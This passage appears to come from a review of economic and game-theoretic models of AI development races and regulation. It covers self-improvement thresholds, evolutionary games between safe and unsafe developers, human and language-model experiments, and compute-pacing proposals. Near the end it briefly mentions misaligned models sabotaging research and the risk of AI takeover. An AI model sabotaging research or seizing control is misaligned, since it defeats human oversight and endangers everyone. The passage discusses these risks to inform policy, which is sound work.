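Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold:

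R = χa/σ.

Here a measures how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute or staff speeds up the feedback and the rising difficulty equally, so R does not change. Compute can move R across 1 only if it also changes a, χ or σ, for example by letting more improvements reach the next system.

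In Burtsev's model, the feedback delay τ is the time before an improvement returns as better research. The extra progress from an improvement cannot grow faster than ln R/τ, however much compute a lab has. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the ceiling is 6.8% a month, and adding a one-month wait lowers it to 5.8%. If the delay is one month, the same wait halves the ceiling, from 41% to 20%. R stays at 1.5 in both cases, so the system still amplifies improvements, but more slowly.

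A rule that kept some improvements out of the next system would lower χ, which could change the regime. With R at 1.2, blocking a quarter of the effect would reduce R to 0.9. This is another inference, although Burtsev notes that human review can become a bottleneck as research speeds up.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between delaying the singularity and preventing it when labour is taken away from capabilities research. With their illustrative values, permanently diverting 20% of the automated workforce to safety or other uses makes the singularity arrive 37% later but does not prevent it. Growth would slow to an exponential only if the diverted share rose with capability, to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

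### Bottlenecks that could keep growth near exponential

Critics of explosive-growth models object that physical and human bottlenecks will stop research from speeding up this much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the human bottleneck into the equations. AI research consists of many necessary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress requires both expanding the share of tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and raising the amount of work each unit of compute does, which is efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, while expanding capability without efficiency gains spreads a fixed stock of computers over more and more tasks.

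Progress accelerates by itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both capability and efficiency. Capability is measured as the most research that could be done with unlimited compute, given the tasks still left to humans. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion because the data are so poor.

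Because 1.07 is so close to the threshold, lowering the return on efficiency research by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. A small friction would not necessarily do this, because it could slow research without lowering the return. For example, a compliance cost that reduced research effort but not its productivity would delay the explosion without preventing it. If the true figure were 2.52, a regulator would have to cut the return by 60% to rule out an explosion.

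Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments, which may be a tighter bottleneck than human labour. It also leaves out training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain independent of scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training compute grows with them. Capability then levels off once compute stops growing, so in that case a cap on compute would change the regime after all.

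Compute may be hard to expand even without a cap. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Jafari and colleagues treat limits on power, memory and bandwidth as mathematical ceilings on the rate of improvement, and propose power caps and evaluation gates to rule out a singularity. This is a limited guarantee, because growth can be dangerously fast without becoming infinite.

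In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He said this before the acceleration that Amodei described in September, but the evidence for bottlenecks is still strong enough that the time each round of research takes probably won't shrink towards zero.

Bottlenecks also limit how much a mandatory wait can slow the developer that obeys it. If rounds never become shorter than a month, a one-month wait in each round can at most halve the speed of progress. If a lab has to wait two months for new chips before its next training run anyway, a one-month inspection in the meantime might not delay the run at all.

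## Safe and unsafe developers racing over short and long periods

Developers choose their speed in the race that Han and colleagues model in *To regulate or not*, whereas the growth equations take it as given. Each developer can follow the slow, costly safety procedures described earlier, or skip them and risk a setback that destroys its earnings. Developers copy whoever earns more instead of planning ahead. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to study contests between animals, to examine which behaviour spreads and whether it leaves developers best off as a group.

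### The rules of the game

Developers meet in pairs, and each pair races to a finish line. The model has nine parameters:

- W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish.
- s is the speed of an unsafe developer when a safe one has speed 1. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds.
- c is what a safe developer pays for precautions in each round.
- b is the market income available in each round, which the pair split in proportion to their speeds.
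- B is the prize for finishing first. Developers who tie share it.
- p_r is the chance that a developer who always skips precautions loses everything. Skipping them half the time halves the chance.
- p_fo is the chance per round that somebody catches an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing in that round.
- Z is the number of developers in the population.
- β measures how strongly developers prefer to copy high earners.

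The examples below use the paper's usual values, c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and Z = 100, and assume that nobody catches unsafe developers, so p_fo = 0.

Each developer's score is its average earnings per round:

- safe against safe: B/2W + b/2 − c
- safe against unsafe: b/(s + 1) − c
- unsafe against safe: (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1))
- unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + b/2)

Unsafe developers reach the prize in fewer rounds, so their prize is multiplied by s. This multiplier is the only reason a population of unsafe developers could gain more from the prize than a population of safe ones.

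Some developers always play safe and some never do. Conditionally safe developers play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move.

To see how strategies spread, suppose developer 1 has a score of f₁ and compares itself with developer 2, whose score is f₂. It switches to developer 2's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

With β = 0.1, a developer copies another with equal earnings half the time and one that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, but this is assumed to be so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. In a large population, the strategy that would earn more if half the developers used each is more likely to take over.

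### Three zones of risk

In a short race the prize dwarfs the market income, so one can ignore b and c. Safe development is collectively better if a safe pair earns more than an unsafe pair, which requires 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads without help only if it does better in an evenly split population. There, a safe developer wins half the prize against its own kind and nothing against unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against safe rivals and half against its own kind, in less time but with a risk of losing it. Safety therefore needs 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

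p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, which divide short races into three zones:

- Above 78% is the compliance zone, where safety is collectively better and prevails unaided.
- Between 33% and 78% is the dilemma zone, where safety is collectively better but unsafe development takes over.
- Below 33% is the innovation zone, where unsafe development is collectively better and also takes over.

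It becomes an equilibrium for all developers to be safe once the risk passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%, because a developer who expects a safe rival then earns more by being safe too. The upper boundary is higher, at 78%, because between these two values it is also an equilibrium for all developers to be unsafe, and imitation usually leads them there.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams in each race, its upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

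### Why the length of the race matters

The table shows earnings per round in races of 100 and one million rounds, assuming a 40% risk of a setback.

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Both unsafe | 46.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 91.4 | 1.4 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers skip precautions and earn 46.2 instead of the 51 they would earn if both were safe. A rule that makes both safe would therefore raise their earnings by about 10%. In the long race, the prize matters little compared with the cost of precautions, which takes half of each safe developer's market income. Two unsafe developers earn about 20% more than two safe ones, even after allowing for setbacks, so the same rule would reduce both developers' earnings.

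With these numbers, unsafe development becomes better for the group than safe development once a race lasts 2,500 rounds. From there to about 14,000 rounds, it also spreads by itself. In longer races, conditionally safe developers start to win out, although the group would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in those races.

That last conclusion looks fragile. A conditionally safe developer who meets an unsafe rival is unsafe from the second round onwards, yet the payoff formulas give it no risk of a setback. If it faced the same 40% risk as its rival, unsafe development would spread in long races too, and there would be no conflict for policy to resolve. The paper's supplementary analysis has a similar result: when a setback also wipes out the rival's earnings, the dilemma zone in long races shrinks and disappears. With this correction,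 there is still a case against penalising risk-taking in a long race, but no longer a case for subsidising it.

The length of the race also determines which penalties work. In a short race, a round's market income is almost nothing compared with the prize, so losing it does little to deter an unsafe developer, and the detection rate p_fo appears in neither boundary. In a long race, market income makes up nearly all of a developer's payoff, so detection becomes the main way to deter unsafe development.

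It may be hard to tell whether a race will be short or long. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, suggested that AI able to do anything humans can would probably take very long to develop, while self-driving cars safer than the average driver would not. If so, the model's policy implications for the most powerful systems depend on a forecast of when they will arrive.

### Penalties in the wrong zone

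If the race lasts 100 rounds but the risk is only 20%, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each per round and two safe ones still earn 51. A penalty that makes both developers play safe then reduces each one's earnings by 17%, because the prize arrives after 100 rounds instead of 67 and the precautions prevent too few setbacks to make up for the delay. The paper calls this over-regulation.

"Collectively" here covers only the developers, because the model leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. If each setback harmed outsiders k times as much as it harmed the developer, safety would be collectively better above a risk of (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k). The boundary would fall from 33% to 17% if outsiders suffered as much harm as the developer, and to about 3% if they suffered nine times as much. Over-regulation is a real possibility for products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, but the innovation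 zone might be tiny for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

### What if the speed advantage compounds?

In this model, a safe developer advances one step per round and an unsafe developer advances s steps. These speeds stay constant throughout the race, so the gap between the developers grows linearly.

Replacing the steps with exponential growth would not move the short-race boundaries, because the two conditions depend on finishing times only through their ratio. If an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one at every level of capability, it reaches any given level in 1/s of the time, whatever the shape of the growth curve.

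The boundaries do move if the unsafe developer's advantage grows during the race. Suppose it starts 1.5 times as fast as the safe developer and gains 1% in speed every round. It then finishes a 100-step race in about 51 rounds instead of 67, as if s were constant at 1.95, and the boundaries rise to 49% and 83%. In a 1,000-step race with a prize large enough to dominate, they rise to 80% and 93%.

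Compounding moves a 40% risk from the dilemma zone to the innovation zone. It therefore makes unsafe development look better for the group, as well as harder to displace. Unsafe development looks better only because the model holds the risk fixed while the unsafe developer gets faster and faster. If faster untested progress also raised p_r, the race could stay in the dilemma zone or even move into the compliance zone.

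Compounding has a harsher effect on market income. In the original model, a safe developer with an unsafe rival keeps 40% of the market however long the race lasts. If market shares were proportional to capability instead, and the unsafe developer's capability doubled 1.5 times as often, the safe developer's share would fall to 3% by the time its own capability had doubled ten times. It would then be spending more on precautions than it earned.

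In the model, all developers also start from the same point, so a slower developer always loses the prize to a faster one. A developer with a large enough head start could accept the slowdown and still finish first.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Speed decides a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines sanctions that affect developers' speed. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the safe developer.

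Such sanctions can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. If both lose one unit of speed, the unsafe developer drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the sanctioner stops. Sanctioners can still win out over unsafe developers at risks above 60%, compared with 78% for safe developers who never punish, because sanctioners do well when they meet each other. If both lose 1.5 units or more, neither finishes, and the boundary falls to 33%, so sanctioners can win out throughout the dilemma zone.

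Sanctions are a problem when they slow the sanctioner a little and the offender a lot. If the sanctioner loses 0.3 in speed and the offender loses 1, the sanctioner moves at 0.7 against the offender's 0.5 and wins the prize. In the model, this favours the sanctioner even if the risk is zero, so the sanction also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone.

Rewards avoid this problem. In the same paper, a safe developer can speed up a safe rival at some loss to itself. Developers who give rewards soon lose out to safe developers who accept them and give nothing, so rewards never become common. They do help safe development start to spread, and unsafe development still takes over when the risk is low. But in the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is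 clearly high.

A regulator who could measure the risk in advance would not face this trade-off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around the problem. Two developers may pledge before the race to be safe, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. A developer who breaks it faces a sanction from its partner or from an outside institution. A developer who never pledged can skip precautions without sanction.

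The five strategies in the version with partner sanctions are:

- pledging and keeping the pledge, without punishing anyone;
- pledging, keeping the pledge and punishing partners who break it;
- pledging and cheating;
- refusing to pledge but being safe anyway;
- refusing to pledge and being unsafe.

In simulations, openly unsafe developers dominated at low risk, pledgers who punish dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who were safe without a pledge dominated at high risk. With weak sanctions, some cheats survived.

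Pledging works so well because pledgers also skip precautions when a rival refuses to pledge, so a refuser gains nothing by exploiting them. Pledgers earn the safe payoff among themselves and the unsafe payoff against refusers, while refusers always earn the unsafe payoff. If pledging is free, pledgers earn more than refusers exactly when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, and the threshold for this is the collective boundary of 33%. Developers don't have to measure the risk, because they imitate those who earn more.

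This result depends on developers bearing the harm from their own setbacks. If the harm falls on others, opting out may be a sound choice for a developer but very bad for everyone else. The pledge also binds only two parties at a time in the model, and the sanctioner must be able to see whether a partner has cheated.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that the dilemma becomes much milder when some developers have far more connections and influence than others. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as players with their own interests. In the basic model, regulators always do better by cutting corners on enforcement, however severe the penalties they could impose on developers. They enforce the rules only if governments reward them for catching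 offenders or if users avoid AI systems whose regulators have a poor record.

### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, and 340 of them completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

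Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. People chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted a difference before collecting the data. They had also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk would matter, but it did not. They added the 10% group later. Their regressions and fitted model suggest somewhat more unsafe play in that group, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

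Players' choices depended more on the other player. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round more than doubled. When both had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. It comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after their main predictions failed. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the direction reverses, and those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe behavior is much stronger. This matters for regulation because a rule that restrains one developer could also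 remove the other's reason to be unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their experiment. When developers imitate success strongly, the model predicts unsafe play in 99% of choices at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one (60%) and 2% at the highest (90%). There was no similar drop in the human data. The model fit the human results only when imitation was very weak and random switching was common. The theory's sharp zones are therefore a poor guide to how a few hundred people behave over about nine rounds, though companies with more time and money at stake may respond more strongly to incentives.

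### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and recorded 60 two-player trajectories from each. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

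A model could have an average close to the human one and still play differently from humans. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of just three of them 95% of the time. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the theory, as it was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

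Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% and 87% of the time. Instructions had a much larger effect, as changing a sentence in the prompt from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

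It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues treat this as a warning about all such simulations. But Qwen was not one of the seven models, and a stronger model might track the race much better.

The theory implies that extra competitors make safety harder to sustain. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs in each round also changed with that number, so these results don't isolate the effect of extra competitors.

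## Firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety

In evolutionary models of the race, a developer either takes precautions or skips them, and it copies whoever earns more. A real company can choose any level of safety in between, and it can anticipate what its rivals will do. Economists therefore also model the race as a budgeting problem, in which each firm divides limited money, staff and compute between speed and safety.

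*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets zero. When e is 0, a team gets as much from a rival's safe AI as from its own, so it has no reason to give up safety. When e is 1, losing to a rival with a safe AI is as bad as a disaster, so a team gains nothing by being careful if that would make it lose.

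More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks does more than skill to decide who wins. Information about who is ahead can raise or lower it. Teams that learn they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that public information is more dangerous only when small leads largely decide the winner. That condition matters for any rule that requires labs to disclose their progress.

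Each team in the 2016 model picks its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out the problem of watching a rival and deciding when to stop, which is the subject of their own models.

### Racing when the expected outcome is bad

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds budgets and market structure. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

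If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives goes up. Firms expect to gain from AGI's arrival when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose.

Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a starker version, in which the shared loss from catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. If the disaster is equally likely whether or not a player races, only the prize affects the choice. The loss doesn't fully cancel when a firm can make its own AI safer, but the incentive to race remains.

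A small model can reproduce these results. Its functions are simplified to keep the arithmetic short and differ from the equations in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper. Suppose n identical firms each have resources R, and a firm puts a share x into speed and the rest into safety.

- A firm reaches AGI at a rate of R × x a year, so its chance of being first is its own x divided by the sum of everyone's.
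- If it is first, the chance of doom equals its x. A firm that spends 20% on speed causes a catastrophe one time in five.
- A safe winner gets 100, and doom costs every firm 100.
- Firms discount the future at a rate r of 10% a year.

A firm's expected payoff is then

U = 100 × (x(1 − x) − Q) / (r/R + X),

where X is the sum of all the firms' speed shares and Q is the sum of their squares. The top of the fraction weighs the firm's chance of a safe win against everyone's chance of causing doom. The bottom makes distant outcomes count for less. Each firm does best when 1 − 4x = U/100. If every firm solves this problem at once, and ρ stands for r/R, the equilibrium share is the positive solution of

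ρ + (n − 1 − 4ρ)x − (3n − 1)x² = 0.

When AGI arrives, each of the n firms has an equal chance of winning, so its expected payoff at that moment is 100 × ((1 − x)/n − x). With three firms, x is 25% and the payoff is exactly zero whatever their resources, which makes three the critical market size here.

With five firms and R = 0.5, each firm puts 28% of its resources into speed and expects to lose 13.6 when AGI arrives. Dropping out would be worse, because in today's terms a firm expects to lose 11.9 if it stays in and 23.7 if it leaves while the other four carry on.

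The critical size in this model is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from doom. If firms thought their loss from doom would be only a tenth of the prize, the critical size would be 12. If they thought the loss would be ten times the prize, it would be 2.1, so two firms would be just below it and three well above. The formula excludes harm to the rest of the world because the firms do not take it into account.

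### When a rule takes resources away

A regulatory cost leaves each firm with less to spend on speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a loss of resources always delays expected arrival, but that it raises the risk of doom at arrival on one side of the critical market size and lowers it on the other. The table shows this in the small model for a rule that takes half of each firm's resources.

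| | Two firms, R = 0.5 | Two firms, R = 0.25 | Five firms, R = 0.5 | Five firms, R = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on speed, and risk of doom at arrival | 22.1% | 22.9% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Expected arrival, in years | 4.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Each firm's expected payoff at arrival | 16.9 | 15.6 | −13.6 | −13.0 |
| Chance of doom within ten years | 19.7% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 26.6% |

With two firms, the rule makes AGI slightly more dangerous when it arrives. With five, it makes AGI slightly safer.

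A firm that hurries makes the race more likely to end now, at a higher risk of disaster, instead of later. When two firms compete, each expects to gain from the race, so it has something to lose by ending it recklessly. Fewer resources delay that gain and so reduce its present value, which makes the firms less patient. When five firms compete, each expects a loss. Fewer resources delay that loss, so each firm has less reason to rush to win before a rival causes a disaster.

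The Harris School's account suggests the same direction: when there are few players, extra resources may let firms invest in safety alongside new capabilities.

The effect is small, though. A 50% loss of resources changed the risk by less than one percentage point. With two firms, the 1% compliance burden that lab staff suggested to Scott Alexander would change the risk by about 0.01 percentage points and delay expected arrival by 16 days. With five firms, it would change the risk by less and delay expected arrival by 5 days. Other functions could give larger numbers, but anyone arguing that ordinary compliance costs make AI more dangerous by reducing safety budgets would need to show a much stronger effect.

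The result also depends on which risk one measures. Even with two firms, the chance of doom within ten years falls from 19.7% to 15.6% because AGI is less likely to have arrived by then, although nothing in this model improves while the firms wait.

A more basic problem with treating regulation as a loss of resources is that many of the costs of AI rules pay for safety work, such as testing. A rule that requires tests a firm would have run anyway takes almost nothing from the firm. If a rule requires additional tests, the firm has fewer resources for speed, but the money still buys some safety. Pure loss better describes paperwork, duplicated audits and staff left idle while waiting for an answer.

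The models also assume that a firm puts whatever it does not spend on speed into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead holds safety effort fixed in a model of three labs, so compute taken out of capability research goes to customers. A lab that slows down in that model gains time for safety research but doesn't spend more on it each month.

### Mergers, compute limits, promises and public projects

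Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four kinds of policy and find that each can improve welfare in some environments.

The case for consolidation follows from the effect of dividing the same resources among more firms. In the small model, the five firms each have R = 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If that total stays the same while the number of firms changes, the results are as follows.

| Number of firms | Risk of doom at arrival | Expected arrival, in years |
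|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 21.2% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 28.0% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 30.1% | 1.3 |

Merging five firms into two cuts the risk by about seven points, while merging the last two cuts it by more than ten. Most of the danger from competition comes from having even one rival, so a merger policy that stops at two large firms would leave much of it in place. A monopoly would bring problems not included in this table, such as high prices and one company's control over a very powerful technology.

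More firms do not mean more danger in every model. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger again comes from having at least two competitors, but additional players make the others less reckless. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI paper, so the difference comes from the set-up rather than a disagreement between economists. A policymaker would want to know which set-up is closer to reality before approving a merger on safety grounds.

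A limit on resources, such as a cap on computing power, could reduce risk at arrival in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they can devote resources to safety as well as capability. The order matters because extra resources make the outcome worse when the market is above the critical size.

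A firm can also benefit from credibly committing to more safety and less speed. Its competitors should then slow down as well, which can leave everyone better off. In the small model with two firms and R = 0.5, if one firm commits to spending 20% on speed instead of 22.1%, the other drops to 21.6%. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 11.6 to 11.9, and its rival's rises to 13.4.

Larger promises don't benefit the firm that makes them. If the first firm commits to 15%, its rival drops only to 20.6% and the first firm's payoff falls to 11.3, lower than if it had promised nothing. But if a rule holds both firms to 15%, each can expect a payoff of 16.5. A firm could thus sincerely want a strict rule for the industry while refusing to follow the same rule alone. Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point about AI leaders who call for regulation while investing billions in development, arguing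 that common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The last policy is for a government to enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. According to the Harris School, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private competitors to be more cautious. But private firms may not always become more cautious. If a public project with the same resources as each private firm joins the two-firm race, devotes 10% of them to speed, and leaves no prize for the others if it wins, the private firms increase the share they devote to speed from 22.1% to 23.0% because they have another rival. The overall risk still falls from 22.1% to 20.7% because the careful project sometimes wins. This benefit depends on the project staying careful, since a public project that raced as hard as the private firms would only add a third competitor.

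### How a weak rule can lower safety

In the models so far, every firm builds its own AI from start to finish. In practice, many products begin with one company training a general-purpose model, which a specialist company then adapts for hospitals, law firms or banks. Lawmakers have to decide which of the two a rule should bind. Colorado's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act all distinguish between developers and the businesses that deploy their models.

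*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this chain. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the producer, the specialist or both. The producer then chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add to each, and the two share the revenue. Either can also opt out.

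A rule that binds only the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no rule at all. The producer knows the specialist must meet the minimum before selling anything, so it can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

The following example shows the steps using quadratic costs, for which Laufer and colleagues prove many of their results. It leaves out performance for brevity. Each point of safety in the final product earns $1 million, which the companies split equally, and adding x points costs a company (x²/100) million dollars.

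Without a rule, each company adds safety until another point would cost it as much as its half of the revenue from that point. Each stops at 25 points, so the product has 50 points of safety and each company makes $18.75 million.

Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 40 points of safety. If the producer invests nothing, the specialist has to add all 40 points to sell the product. The producer then makes $20 million, which is more than before, and the specialist's profit falls to $4 million. The product had 50 points of safety without the rule, and now it has 40.

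In this example, a minimum below 37.5 points has no effect, because the producer earns more by investing its usual 25. A minimum between 37.5 and 50 points backfires. Above 50, safety improves on the unregulated level, although the specialist may give up if the minimum is too high and the producer does too little. Laufer and colleagues show that a minimum can backfire only if it is at or below the level of safety the market would have reached without a rule. In their quadratic model, there is always a minimum that backfires if the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule.

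Applying the requirement only to the producer avoids the problem. If the producer must deliver 40 points, the specialist still adds its usual 25, and the product reaches 65.

Setting minimums for both companies is not enough if the minimums are weak. If the producer must provide 10 points of safety and the final product must reach 40, the producer makes $19 million by meeting only its minimum, which is more than $18.75 million. Safety again falls to 40.

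With stricter minimums, both companies can gain. If the producer must reach 50 points and the final product 100, each company adds 50 and makes $25 million. Neither would do this alone, because it would pay the full cost of each extra point and receive half the revenue. Under the rule, each company can count on the other to add its 50 points. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 105,651 combinations of minimums for one pair of companies. Safety fell in one region of those combinations, and in another both companies earned more than they would without regulation.

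To avoid backfiring, a regulation must either set a minimum safety level for the final product above what the market already provides or impose a meaningful requirement on the company that moves first. Both are difficult. A regulator may not know how safe products would have been without the rule, and a lawmaker who starts with a low minimum to limit the burden on business could set it in the range where the rule does harm.

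The model also treats safety as something each company adds to and the next step preserves. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, especially when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If adaptation does weaken them, a strict requirement for the producer would protect less than the example suggests, and the final product would need its own minimum safety standard.

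## Cutting research compute while total compute keeps growing

In budget models of the race, each firm has a fixed pool of resources. But a frontier lab's pool of compute may be doubling every six months, so a rule that limits research to a fixed share of it would still allow more research every month. How long such a rule delays AI depends on the size of the cut and on how quickly growing compute makes up for it.

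### Four proposals for pacing a lab

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for a US government that wants to slow frontier development. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving towards those that would work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. During a pause, companies could still stockpile training data, and their staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

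Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Most research mixes safety with capabilities, and an auditor would struggle to separate them. Publication reduces this problem, because a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be sharing those improvements with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore begin with a 5% minimum for safety and raise it once the publication rules worked. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data, so that they could not use customer compute for research indirectly.

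Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could set a minimum age for the models that companies use for AI research. If a model had to be nine months old, the public could use it before it helped build its successor. The delay would also postpone any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research.

The group would prefer a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk. A company could meet the cap with safer designs or better monitoring instead of slowing down. But the forecasts would be subjective, companies would pressure the assessors, and a malicious government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Even 1% is far more risk than other industries accept. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows at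 most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The group has since focused on verification. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs, including an age limit on models, requires auditors to check how a company uses its compute. Otherwise the company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, combine such checks with a 15% cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

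### A model of the takeoff period

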